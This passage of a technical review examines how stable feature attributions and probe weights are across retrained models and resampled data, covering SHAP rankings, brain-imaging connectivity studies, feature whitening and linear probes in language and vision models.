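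The proof is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. If two models rank features differently, a single ranking can't match both. The important question is when retrained models disagree, which Caraker and colleagues answer with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the population and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them, each comes first in half of the models.

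This argument depends mainly on symmetry, since two uncorrelated features with equal effects would also swap ranks between samples. Collinearity makes near-ties more common and the differences noisier, but it doesn't by itself force the order to flip. The preprint's results support this. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, two features that correlate at 0.98 and have similar importance were ranked in the less common order in 48% of 50 models, close to the maximum of 50%. Two others that correlate at 0.82 but differ in importance flipped in only 2%. On a set of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

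The preprint's formulas for the size of the problem need stronger assumptions. For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's attribution is proportional to how often trees split on it, and that the numbers of splits follow particular formulas. These assumptions imply that the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of a correlated one, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.95 this predicts a ratio of about 10, while the split counts in their simulations had ratios between 1.3 and 2.6. They call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction. The preprint is also wrong that lasso regression, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights, always keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group. For example, two features that correlate at 0.1 and have true weights of 0.3 can both keep weights of about 0.25.

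Software has checked the proofs, but this doesn't show that real models satisfy the proofs' assumptions. The work is a preprint and its three researchers list no institution, so independent replication of the experiments would be particularly useful.

### Instability in 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority. Fifty-two datasets (68%) met this definition.

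One pair of features is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, even if neither feature matters much to the predictions, and datasets with more features have many more pairs. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of those with 20 or more.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose flip rate is slightly above 10%. They put the chance of detecting such a pair at 32% in one passage and at about 60% in another. But the test can also flag pairs below the 10% threshold. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% shows three or more flips in 20 models by chance about 8% of the time, so a dataset with 30 such pairs would probably count as unstable. The survey shows that flips are common, but not that most feature rankings are unreliable.

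The choice of test data also affected the results. In the breast cancer experiment, 37% of all feature pairs were unstable when each seed used a different split into training and test data, compared with 23% when the split was fixed. Without random subsampling of rows and columns, the boosting software produced identical rankings for every seed.

Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP on the same data: 91% of pairs were unstable with permutation importance, compared with 41% with SHAP. Neural networks were also less stable than boosted trees, with 87% of pairs unstable compared with 37% for the trees. Most of the neural networks' instability came from the networks themselves rather than the SHAP approximation. Repeating the approximate SHAP calculation on one network made only 11% of pairs unstable.

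A simulation of loan decisions used five correlated income features and 25 models. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% received a different main reason for their rejection depending on which model provided the explanation.

### Averaging across retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models with different seeds and averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values. They report a tie when the average difference between two features is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the loan simulation, averaging made every applicant's main reason stable, although the income features were tied in 12% of cases. In another simulation, where features correlate at 0.9, averaging reduced the flip rate from 19% to 4%.

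Averaging SHAP values across models takes 25 times as much training and gives a less complete ranking. The average also describes a family of models, so it may not match the model that made a particular decision. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning, alongside the average.

Some pairs need far more than 25 models. For the breast cancer pair that correlates at 0.98, the flip rate was 45% with single models and with averages of ten, and 30% with averages of 25. It dropped to zero with averages of 50, but the pool contained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. Averages of 25 from this pool also share many models, so 30% is probably too low. The preprint's formula gives a required number of about 120.

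Averaging also can't remove errors that all the models share. If every model learns from the same dataset, then approximately

variance of the average = variance due to the dataset + variance due to training / M

where M is the number of models. As M grows, the ranking settles on the order that this dataset favors, and a new dataset may favor another. For two features that are exactly interchangeable in the population, the averages would still come out in either order on new data, however many models the researcher trained.

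### Other studies of SHAP stability

Several journal articles from 2026 measured the stability of SHAP rankings in particular applications. *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits* compared rankings across 20 combinations of classifier and resampling strategy using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree. W was 0.95 for five broad personality traits, whose highest variance inflation factor was 1.22, and 0.85 for 15 traits, whose highest was 3.35.

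Permutation importance showed a similar difference, with values of 0.99 and 0.88. The less collinear set had steadier rankings by both measures, which fits the theory. But it had only a third as many traits to rank, which could also explain the difference.

Small changes in procedure can produce high agreement. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* reports an average rank correlation of 0.94 over 20 seeds, but the data were synthetic. The article also gives conflicting descriptions of the training, with each network both reinitialized and retrained from a saved checkpoint. If the networks shared that checkpoint, they would agree more than networks trained from scratch.

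Feature rankings can also be stable across seeds within one model type but differ between types. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), a preprint, the rank correlation between seeds averaged 0.92 for a linear model and 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles. The top-five lists of two different models had an average overlap of 0.44, or about three shared features, although the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. *Explainable machine learning framework with Granger-based temporal predictive validation* found similarly limited agreement between the SHAP ranking of a tree model and the standardized weights of a penalized linear model. Its 60 economic indicators were extremely collinear, with one pair correlated at 0.9999, and the researchers recommend interpreting clusters of indicators rather than individual ones.

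### Retraining a model and refitting a probe

These results don't apply directly to linear probes, because refitting a probe leaves the network unchanged. With a ridge penalty, least squares and logistic regression each have a single best solution for a given dataset. Refitting the probe on the same activations with another seed therefore gives the same weights, apart from small differences if the optimizer stops early. The instability comes from fitting the probe to different examples.

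Averaging 25 refits won't help much either. If there are many examples per feature, weights averaged over bootstrap samples are close to the full-sample weights and have nearly the same sampling error. Averaging absolute values, as Caraker and colleagues do with SHAP, can hide the problem. In the two-feature example, a feature with a true weight of zero would have an average absolute weight of 0.21 across new samples, compared with 0.33 for one with a true weight of 0.3. Their average signed weights would be close to the true values.

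Entry 17 of an activation can represent something different each time a network is retrained from scratch, whereas an income column means the same thing in every loan model. Averaging the weights or structure coefficients of entry 17 over retrained networks would therefore be meaningless unless the researcher first aligned the networks' activations.

Words in the input do keep their identity. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five seeds and ranked the words in test sentences by how much attention they received. The order flipped in more than 10% of the runs for 14.5% of neighboring word pairs, including "not" and "bad". They describe this as preliminary evidence because attention weights are not SHAP values. All five runs also started from the same pretrained model, so the result is weak evidence of how much explanations would vary between language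 models trained from scratch.

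## Split-sample studies in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers have compared weights with activation patterns on real data with more features than a typical language-model probe has. They fit penalized linear models to tens of thousands of strongly correlated features, and the largest datasets include enough people to fit a separate model to each half of the sample.

The features usually describe functional connectivity. A person rests in a scanner that records activity across the brain. Researchers divide the brain into regions and correlate the activity of every pair over time. Each correlation is one feature, called a connection. With 376 regions, there are 376 × 375 / 2 = 70,500 connections, which are collinear partly because each region is involved in 375 of them. A model uses the connections to predict something about the person, such as a test score.

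### Predicting cognition in 400 adults

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, used scans of 958 young adults. In each of 100 random draws, they selected 400 people from different families, split them into two groups of 200 and fitted the same type of model to each group. Each model predicted fluid intelligence (solving visual puzzles), crystallized intelligence (vocabulary), an overall cognition score or sex. They measured reliability as the intraclass correlation between the weights from the two groups. Because they first standardized each set of weights, this equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets.

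The model types included lasso, ridge regression and kernel ridge regression. Kernel ridge regression predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar connectivity, and researchers can convert the fitted model into weights on the connections.

| Target | Accuracy of ridge (r) | Reliability of lasso weights | Reliability of ridge weights | Reliability of kernel ridge weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
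| Fluid intelligence | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Crystallized intelligence | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The models predicted cognition with modest accuracy, but their weights hardly agreed between samples. The weights agreed more in denser models than in lasso, which keeps only some of the features and can easily pick a different one from a correlated group in the next sample. Refitting lasso or ridge to the same people from new random starting points gave reliabilities above 0.99, so the optimizer didn't cause the disagreement.

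The models predicting sex used the same connections, so noisy measurement of the connections can't be the whole explanation either. Tian and Zalesky suggest that people solve cognitive tasks with different strategies, so that several sets of weights predict about equally well. A simpler explanation is that connectivity is only weakly related to cognition. With the same number of people, the weights for cognition and sex are about equally noisy, but those for cognition contain less signal.

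Brain researchers call the step from weights to the activation pattern the Haufe transformation. It raised average reliability for cognition but also made reliability vary much more across splits. For ridge regression, average reliability rose from 0.11 to 0.18 for fluid intelligence and from 0.15 to 0.36 for crystallized intelligence, while the standard deviation across splits rose from 0.04 to 0.25 and from 0.04 to 0.18, respectively. For sex, average reliability with kernel ridge regression fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44. Tian and Zalesky therefore warn that the transformation can perform unpredictably.

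One typical split on fluid intelligence produced different patterns in the two halves of the sample. After the transformation, the temporal cortex had positive values in one half, while the prefrontal cortex and striatum were more positive in the other. Two research teams with 200 people each could have published quite different accounts of which regions matter.

Doubling the sample to 400 people per half brought only modest improvements. Using fewer, larger brain networks helped more. Going from 300 networks to 15 cut the number of connections from 44,850 to 105 and raised the reliability of the ridge weights for cognition from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but accuracy fell by 9% to 45%.

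Earlier studies made weights look more reliable because they compared them between cross-validation folds. When Tian and Zalesky did the same, they got reliabilities above 0.98 for ridge weights that barely agreed between separate groups. Most of the agreement between folds comes from shared participants, since by the earlier overlap formula even pure noise has an expected cosine of 0.89 with ten folds.

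### A larger study of children

In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 5,260 unrelated children from a study across the United States. The data included 87,571 connections for each child. The models predicted 36 measures: 16 of cognition, 9 of personality traits related to impulsivity and 11 of mental health.

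Chen and colleagues grouped the study sites into ten clusters and put five in each half, which gave about 2,630 children per half. They used all 126 possible splits. Children from the same site were always in the same half, so an attribution had to hold across different sites to count as reliable.

The average reliabilities with the full sample are listed below. The plain correlations are t statistics from relating each connection to the measure separately, so they don't depend on the model.

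| Measures | Model | Accuracy (r) | Activation pattern | Weights | Plain correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Kernel ridge | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| | Lasso | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Personality | Kernel ridge | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| | Ridge | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| | Lasso | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Mental health | Kernel ridge | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
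| | Ridge | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| | Lasso | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The split-sample results are strong evidence that patterns are more stable than weights under these conditions. With kernel ridge regression, patterns estimated from 200 children were more reliable than weights estimated from 2,630. Chen and colleagues recommend against interpreting regression weights even in samples of a few thousand people.

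The patterns were also similar across model types. Chen and colleagues included random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and the patterns of any two model types correlated at 0.63 to 0.97. For cognition, the forests' patterns had a reliability of 0.76, compared with 0.01 for a form of permutation importance designed for correlated features. However, a pattern is only a linear summary of a nonlinear model. The comparison also put permutation importance at a disadvantage, because forests of 100 shallow trees could use at most 1,500 of the 87,571 connections.

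A model can have a reliable pattern and still predict poorly. The kernel ridge predictions of mental health correlated with the actual measures at only 0.07, so they accounted for about 0.5% of the variance, yet their patterns had a reliability of 0.53. These patterns show fairly consistently what the predicted score varies with, even though that score gives very little information about a child's mental health.

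### Why the pattern beat the plain correlations

An unpenalized least-squares pattern equals the plain covariances, so the advantage over plain correlations must come from the penalty or from a difference in units.

Chen and colleagues speculate that the penalty pulls predictions toward the average and makes them more reliable than the measured behavior. Any such gain would come from ridge shrinking low-variance components most, which smooths the pattern. Shrinking every prediction by the same proportion would only rescale the pattern.

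Suppose the data have one component with variance 100 and 100 components with variance 1. The target has variance 1, correlates at 0.05 with the large component and is unrelated to the others. With 1,000 people and λ/n = 4, the expected squared lengths are:

| Part of the vector | Plain covariances | Ridge pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, on the large component | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| Noise on the large component | 0.10 | 0.092 |
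| Noise on the 100 small components | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Share that is signal | 56% | 71% |

The penalty removes nearly all the noise on the small components and leaves most of the signal. If the target behavior were related to a small component instead, the penalty would remove most of the signal too. The penalty therefore helps only if the behavior is related to patterns that many connections share.

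The example may also explain why Tian and Zalesky found such variable results. After smoothing, nearly all of the pattern lies along one component. The patterns from two halves of the data agree almost perfectly if that component has the same sign in both, and are almost opposite if it doesn't. In this example, the signs would differ in about 11% of pairs. Smoothing can therefore raise the average agreement while making any single split less informative.

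Part of the pattern's advantage over the t statistic may come from units. Chen and colleagues computed the pattern as a covariance, which is larger for high-variance connections, whereas a t statistic doesn't depend on a connection's scale. Using correlations for both would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the units. The lasso pattern's small advantage fits either explanation, because the lasso penalty doesn't preferentially shrink low-variance components the way ridge does.

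### Reliable and correct

An attribution can be the same in every sample and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues prove this by splitting its expected error into two parts. Let f be the vector of attributions from one sample, f̄ its average over all possible samples and g the true values. Then

average of |f − g|² = |f̄ − g|² + average of |f − f̄|²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance between samples. The formula follows from writing f − g as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − g) and expanding the square. The cross term disappears because f − f̄ averages to zero. Low variance is therefore necessary for a low error but not sufficient, because the bias may be large.

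Their extreme example is a penalty so strong that every weight is nearly zero. These weights hardly vary, but they aren't close to the true ones. A more realistic case would be a study in which children who moved more in the scanner also had lower test scores. Connections distorted by movement would then appear in the pattern of both halves, however large the sample.

The proof concerns variance, while the reported reliabilities are intraclass correlations, which measure something slightly different. Dividing every weight by ten divides the variance by 100 but leaves the intraclass correlation unchanged. Accurate estimates can also have a low intraclass correlation if the features hardly differ.

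A second result connects attribution errors to prediction errors. Assume that the target really is a linear function of the features plus noise, and let dₖ be the error in the weight on principal component k, whose variance is Vₖ. The three kinds of squared error are then averages over samples of

- error in the weights: Σ dₖ²
- extra prediction error: Σ Vₖdₖ²
- error in the pattern: Σ Vₖ²dₖ²

A weight error of 1 on a component with variance 0.01 adds 1 to the first sum, 0.01 to the second and 0.0001 to the third. Weight errors on low-variance components therefore hardly affect predictions. The pattern formula also assumes that the sample covariances are close to the true ones, which is doubtful with 2,630 children and 87,571 connections.

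### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Tian and Zalesky found that finer brain maps improved predictions but made the weights less reliable, and they concluded that accuracy and reliability trade off. When Chen and colleagues compared the 36 measures, they found instead that the measures the models predicted more accurately also had more reliable attributions. For kernel ridge, the correlation between accuracy and reliability was 0.78 for patterns, 0.94 for plain correlations and 0.97 for weights.

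Both findings can be true. A behavior with a stronger link to connectivity gives the model more signal, which improves both accuracy and reliability, as Tian and Zalesky's comparison of sex with cognition also shows. A finer map leaves the behavior unchanged but divides the brain into more features, which are noisier and more similar to each other. These features can add detail that helps prediction, but they make it harder to tell which feature should get the weight.

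Changing the model had no consistent effect. In the children's data, ordinary ridge predicted cognition better than kernel ridge (0.25 against 0.16), but its pattern was less reliable (0.68 against 0.75). The study's 2022 preprint, *There is no fundamental trade-off between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, made a stronger claim than the published article, which concludes only that the trade-off isn't universal. The published conclusion fits the evidence better, because Chen and colleagues used only one brain map and so didn't test the trade-off that Tian and Zalesky had found.

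### How far the two studies disagree

The studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether brain attributions can be reliable, but they also differ in many ways.

| | Tian and Zalesky | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Adults aged 22 to 37 | Children |
| People per half | 200 or 400 | Up to about 2,630 |
| Scan time per person | About an hour | At most 20 minutes |
| Halves | People from different families | Different study sites |
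| Pattern reliability for cognition, kernel ridge | 0.23 to 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Weight reliability for cognition, kernel ridge | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.16 |

Sample size explains most of the difference for patterns. If q is the share of a pattern's squared length that is signal, then q / (1 − q) grows in proportion to the number of people. A reliability of 0.75 with 2,630 children therefore implies about 0.31 with 400 and 0.19 with 200. Chen and colleagues also drew smaller samples from their own data, and describe their results at a sample size of 400 as consistent with the reliabilities below 0.4 that Tian and Zalesky found. The Chen article doesn't make clear whether 400 is the size of each half or of both together, but the conclusion is the same either way. Doubling a small sample raises reliability only modestly, and Tian and Zalesky's samples were too small to show the rest of the increase.

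Sample size can't explain the reliability of the weights, however. They were no more reliable with 2,630 children per half than with 200 adults, although Chen and colleagues found that weights became more reliable with larger samples in their own data. The children's scans were shorter and so measured each connection less precisely, which probably lowered reliability, and differences between sites may have lowered it too. By the same rough formula, raising the reliability of the children's kernel ridge weights from 0.16 to 0.75 would take about 41,000 people per half.

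The studies also seem to disagree about plain correlations. Tian and Zalesky report that these were the most reliable measure in their study, though still below 0.4, but Chen and colleagues cite the same study as finding patterns more reliable. For crystallized intelligence, the kernel ridge pattern averaged 0.39, so any advantage for plain correlations there was tiny. Tian and Zalesky may have been comparing plain correlations only with untransformed weights. The two studies' comparisons also differed slightly, because Tian and Zalesky standardized the connections before computing patterns, whereas Chen and colleagues used covariances. For now, the advantage of patterns over weights is well established for this kind of data, but their advantage over plain correlations rests mainly on the larger study.

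### Whitening the features first

A different approach is to change the features before fitting the model. Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening*, object that the activation pattern deals with collinearity only afterwards and ignores what researchers already know about the brain, such as the strong correlation between matching regions on the left and right. They replace each such pair with two uncorrelated variables close to the originals, as in the first step of Johnson's relative weights. For two standardized features that correlate at 0.95, the new variables are

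z₁ = 2.59x₁ − 1.88x₂
z₂ = 2.59x₂ − 1.88x₁

Petiton and colleagues then fit a ridge-penalized logistic regression to the new variables and convert its weights back into weights on the original features. They used brain scans from 861 people to test the method on distinguishing patients with bipolar disorder from healthy controls, and scans from 604 people to do the same for schizophrenia. Each person's 280 features were the grey matter and fluid volumes of 140 brain regions. The method fully whitened the grey matter and fluid volumes within each region but only partly whitened the volumes from the left and right sides of the brain, because the correlation between the two sides might itself differ between patients and controls.

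The area under the ROC curve hardly changed after whitening, going from 0.764 to 0.762 for bipolar disorder and from 0.817 to 0.810 for schizophrenia. The ranking of regions changed more. Before whitening, the four largest weights for schizophrenia were on the right and left pallidum and the right and left putamen, which are deep in the brain. Afterwards, only the right pallidum and right putamen remained among the top seven.

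Petiton and colleagues consider the new weights more interpretable because they agree better with published meta-analyses of the two disorders, although the overall correlations for schizophrenia were still not significant. Those meta-analyses compare patients and controls one region at a time. Plain class-mean differences would therefore be the natural baseline, but the study doesn't include them.

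Whitening may also make the weights less stable. Without a penalty, it would change nothing, because the converted weights would equal the ordinary ones. With a penalty, the original features benefit from strong shrinkage of the poorly determined difference between near-duplicates. After full whitening, the sum and the difference have equal variance, so the penalty shrinks both equally. Take the earlier example with true weights of 0.4 and 0.2, a correlation of 0.95, 100 examples and a least-squares fit:

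| Method, with λ = 20 | Average weights | Standard error of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge on the original features | 0.29 and 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Ridge after whitening | 0.33 and 0.17 | about 0.2 |

Whitening keeps the true two-to-one ratio on average but removes most of the stability that the penalty provided. This suggests caution about the schizophrenia result, because a sample determines the difference between left and right least well.

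The reported standard deviations don't settle the matter because they come from ten overlapping folds. For a simple linear estimate, the standard deviation across ten folds is about a third of the standard error. On that basis, the bipolar weight of 0.176 for fluid in the left third ventricle, with a standard deviation of 0.060, has a standard error of about 0.18, so the true weight could easily be zero. Fitting the method to separate halves of the patients, as in the connectivity studies, would be a much better test.

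Petiton and colleagues also expect that whitening all the features together would give results closely related to the activation pattern, but for least squares with a ridge penalty, the weights converted back to the original features would be proportional to the unpenalized weights. The weights on the whitened variables fall between the unpenalized weights and the activation pattern. In the earlier two-feature suppressor example, the suppressor's value relative to the other feature's is −0.71 for standardized weights, −0.41 for weights on the whitened variables and 0 for the pattern.

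Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for suppressors in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, concluding that whitening offers no fundamental protection against crediting them. They analyzed five whitening and related methods in a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict, removed the suppressor's weight, and they note that this result won't hold with more features. In tests on small images with known informative pixels, whitening often made explanations more accurate, but the improvement varied greatly among 16 attribution methods.

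## Refitted probes in language and vision models

For language models, the most direct comparison of weights with patterns comes from an appendix by Mehrafarin and Konstas.

### 150 probes, each fitted five times

The researchers trained a probe for each of their 25 tasks at three late layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for a total of 150 probes. For each probe, they divided the task's questions into five folds and fitted the probe five times, leaving out a different fold each time. All the hidden states from one question stayed in the same fold. They then recorded the cosine similarity between the two least similar versions of each probe.

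| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, least similar pair | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Activation patterns, least similar pair | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Class-mean differences, least similar pair | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights compared with pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern compared with class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes' accuracy varied much less than their weights did. The area under the ROC curve had a median standard deviation of 0.011 across folds. This fits the theory that collinearity makes weights uncertain without making predictions much worse.

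Any two of the five training sets share 75% of their examples, which raises the cosines between their probes. The overlap correction turns weight cosines of 0.82 and 0.84 into signal shares of about 0.28 and 0.36, and a pattern cosine of 0.99 into about 0.96. Two probes fitted to separate sets of questions would then have a cosine of roughly 0.3 between their weights and roughly 0.96 between their patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas don't make this correction, and it is only a rough estimate for penalized logistic weights. Using the least similar of ten pairs also makes every estimate somewhat too low.

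The low signal share for weights is less surprising given how few independent examples there are. A typical LLaMA task has 250 questions with about 185 states each, and 17% of the states led to a correct answer. After balancing the classes, each training set has roughly 12,600 states for 4,096 dimensions. But these states come from only 200 questions, and states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

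Four features of the comparison make the gap between weights and patterns hard to measure exactly.

- Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted the probes to standardized states but compared the vectors in raw units, so a few high-variance dimensions could give the patterns a cosine of 0.99 while most of their entries vary a lot.
- They chose the penalty anew for each fit, from values that differ by factors of ten. Take a ridge probe on two components with variances of 1 and 0.01 and unpenalized weights of 1 each. Raising λ/n from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a new weight vector whose cosine with the old one is 0.96, without any sampling error. The least similar pair may often be one with different penalties.
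- They have no shuffled-label baseline for the cosines. They did train control probes, including some on labels shuffled among states at the same position in the reasoning, but used them only to check accuracy. Those probes had an average area under the curve of 0.55 for LLaMA, compared with 0.84 for the real ones. Their cosines would be a useful baseline, although this shuffling also breaks up the runs of equal labels within a chain, which probably makes the noise too small.
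- They report activation patterns but no correlations for individual dimensions. The results therefore don't show how stable the structure coefficients or their rank order would be.

The cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 between weights and patterns also need some care. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute size, so 0.30 may look like real agreement. But a probe's weights can never have a negative cosine with its own pattern, because

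w·a = wᵀCov(x)w = Var(s)

and a variance can't be negative. Some agreement is guaranteed, and a cosine of 0.30 still means an angle of about 73 degrees.

Even with these problems, the comparison is good evidence that patterns are more stable than weights in this setting, because the difference is large and appears in two models across 25 tasks. The size of the advantage in comparable units remains unknown.

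### When the training data are perfectly separable

The penalty matters most when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. If a probe has at least as many dimensions as examples, it can nearly always separate the two classes in its training data perfectly, whatever the labels.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on a late layer of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to detect 148 concepts such as horses, cars and buildings. Each probe had 50 training images with the concept and 50 without it. Logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, but the probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images.

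With perfect separation and no penalty, logistic regression has no best set of weights. An example on the correct side of the boundary with a score of 1 has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. Doubling all the weights doubles the score and lowers the loss to 0.13, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.00005. Larger weights always fit better, so they keep growing until the optimizer stops. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore interpreted only the direction of the weights, not their length.

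Without a ridge penalty, the direction of the weights can also depend on how the probe is trained, so two researchers could get different weights from the same images. Ordinary gradient descent moves toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, the same one that a linear support vector machine (SVM) finds. It gets there very slowly, so the result can depend on when training stops. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, produced clearly different distributions of weights.

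Large datasets can be separable too. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear classifier with many dimensions can usually fit random labels when there are fewer than two examples per dimension. On a task about recognizing geometric shapes, only 4% of LLaMA's states led to a correct answer, so each balanced training set has about 5,500 states for 4,096 dimensions. An unpenalized probe could therefore fit almost any labels on that task, and the penalty largely determines the probe's weights.

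Perfect separation also makes the activation pattern less informative. If a least-squares probe has more dimensions than examples and reproduces every training label exactly, its scores on those examples equal the labels. Its pattern is then proportional to the difference between the class means, whichever of the infinitely many perfect weight vectors the fit returned. The pattern would be stable because the class means are stable, but it would contain no information about the probe. Computing the pattern on held-out examples avoids this problem.

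Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an accurate probe detects the intended concept. They collected each probe's false positives, such as images without a horse that the horse probe classified as containing one. For each concept, they then trained a second probe to separate 50 of these false positives from ordinary images without the concept. The second probes were trained without any examples of the concept, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%. Their weights had an average cosine of 0.62 with those of the original probes, compared with 0.44 between the sink and toilet probes.

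They conclude that the original probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept, such as the settings where horses usually appear. The 74% accuracy supports this. The cosine is weaker evidence because the procedure creates some of the similarity. Both probes used the same 50 negative images, and the false positives were images that already scored high on the first probe.

### How the penalty changes the top features

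In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) investigated which features a truth probe uses in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They described the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few of 16,384 learned features. But the features that a logistic probe weighted most heavily depended on the regularization penalty.

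They compared the top 30 features of three penalized probes with those of an unpenalized probe. They report the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The software sets the penalty with a parameter C, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

| C | Jaccard index | Shared features out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 18 |
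| 0.01 | 0.07 | 4 |

Training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting, so it gave little reason to prefer one list over another. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the features the probe relies on aren't well defined unless someone arbitrarily fixes the penalty, and they left the logistic probe out of their main experiments.

This result measures sensitivity to the penalty, since the statements stayed the same. The ridge formulas imply such a change, because a stronger penalty shrinks weights on low-variance directions most, so other features move up the list. The unpenalized probe is also a doubtful reference point. Training accuracy reached 100% for at least one setting, and if this happened in the unpenalized fit, its weights also depended on the optimizer.

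A top-30 list can also exaggerate small changes, because features just above and below the cut-off easily swap places. These swaps could explain a few of the differences at C = 1, but hardly a drop to four shared features. Cross-validation would make the choice of penalty less arbitrary, though the top features could still change if a new sample led to a different penalty.

### Mean-difference probing

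One way to avoid choosing a penalty is to use the difference between class means as the probe. In language-model research, this goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark called it mass-mean probing and used it to look for a direction that separates true from false statements. They argued that logistic regression can miss this direction when the activations also vary along another direction that isn't orthogonal to it, because the weights tilt to cancel the unwanted variation. Haufe and colleagues had described essentially the same problem for brain recordings.

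Marks and Tegmark used the difference between the class means as the direction that represents truth. To classify new statements like those in the training data, they corrected this direction for the within-class covariance, which gives the weights of discriminant analysis.

Vision researchers had already used mean differences. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, credit the method to a 2019 dissertation by Tyler Martin at the University of Cambridge. It has since acquired other names, including PatternCAV and FastCAV. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples, instead of the mean of those without the concept. With n₁ examples without the concept, n₂ with it, and class means m₁ and m₂, this gives

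m₂ − (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / (n₁ + n₂) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂) × (m₂ − m₁)

so both methods find exactly the same direction.

A stable direction isn't necessarily an accurate classifier. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a vision model fine-tuned to recognize individual gorillas in camera-trap images. They fitted probes to its activations to predict a gorilla's sex, and tested them on gorillas that neither the model nor the probes had seen in training. Logistic regression and a linear SVM both had an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.91, while the mean difference reached only 0.77.

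Part of the reason may be sampling error. The probes' many thousands of images came from only 46 gorillas of known sex, 15 males and 31 females. A model trained to tell individuals apart presumably uses its highest-variance directions to do so. The difference between the male and female means will then include many accidental differences between those particular animals. A fitted probe can give high-variance directions less weight. But the mean difference could also perform worse even with unlimited data, because it ignores the covariance within classes.

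The logistic probe and the SVM had nearly the same accuracy at every layer, so they rank the gorilla images about equally well, but their weights may still differ.

Nolting and colleagues refitted the probes in two other ways. First, they used one randomly chosen image per gorilla and repeated this 32 times. The probes still separated the sexes well in the middle and late layers. Each repeat used the same 46 gorillas, so this tests sensitivity to the choice of images, not animals. Second, they left out one gorilla at a time, a form of jackknife that treats the animal as the unit. The area under the curve changed by at most 0.016.

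These checks measured how well the probes predict but did not measure how much their weights changed. The weights might be less stable than the predictions, because some training images affect them much more than others. Young adult male gorillas, which are hard to tell from females, were about four times as common among the most influential training images as in the training data overall. A new sample with fewer of these males could give a noticeably different probe direction even if accuracy stayed about the same.

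Probes can transfer between models even when the cosine between them is low. The cosine between the sex probes for the original vision model and the gorilla-trained version fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Yet a probe from one version usually worked well on the other, and transfer deteriorated only near the output. Fine-tuning changes the activations themselves, so some of the difference between the probes would exist even if refitting a probe on each model gave perfectly stable weights.

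### Predicting activations from labels

Mean differences can also confuse two labels that are correlated. Suppose 80% of the true statements in a dataset are affirmative, such as "Paris is in France", while 80% of the false ones contain a negation. The mean difference between true and false statements then includes much of the difference between affirmative and negated ones.

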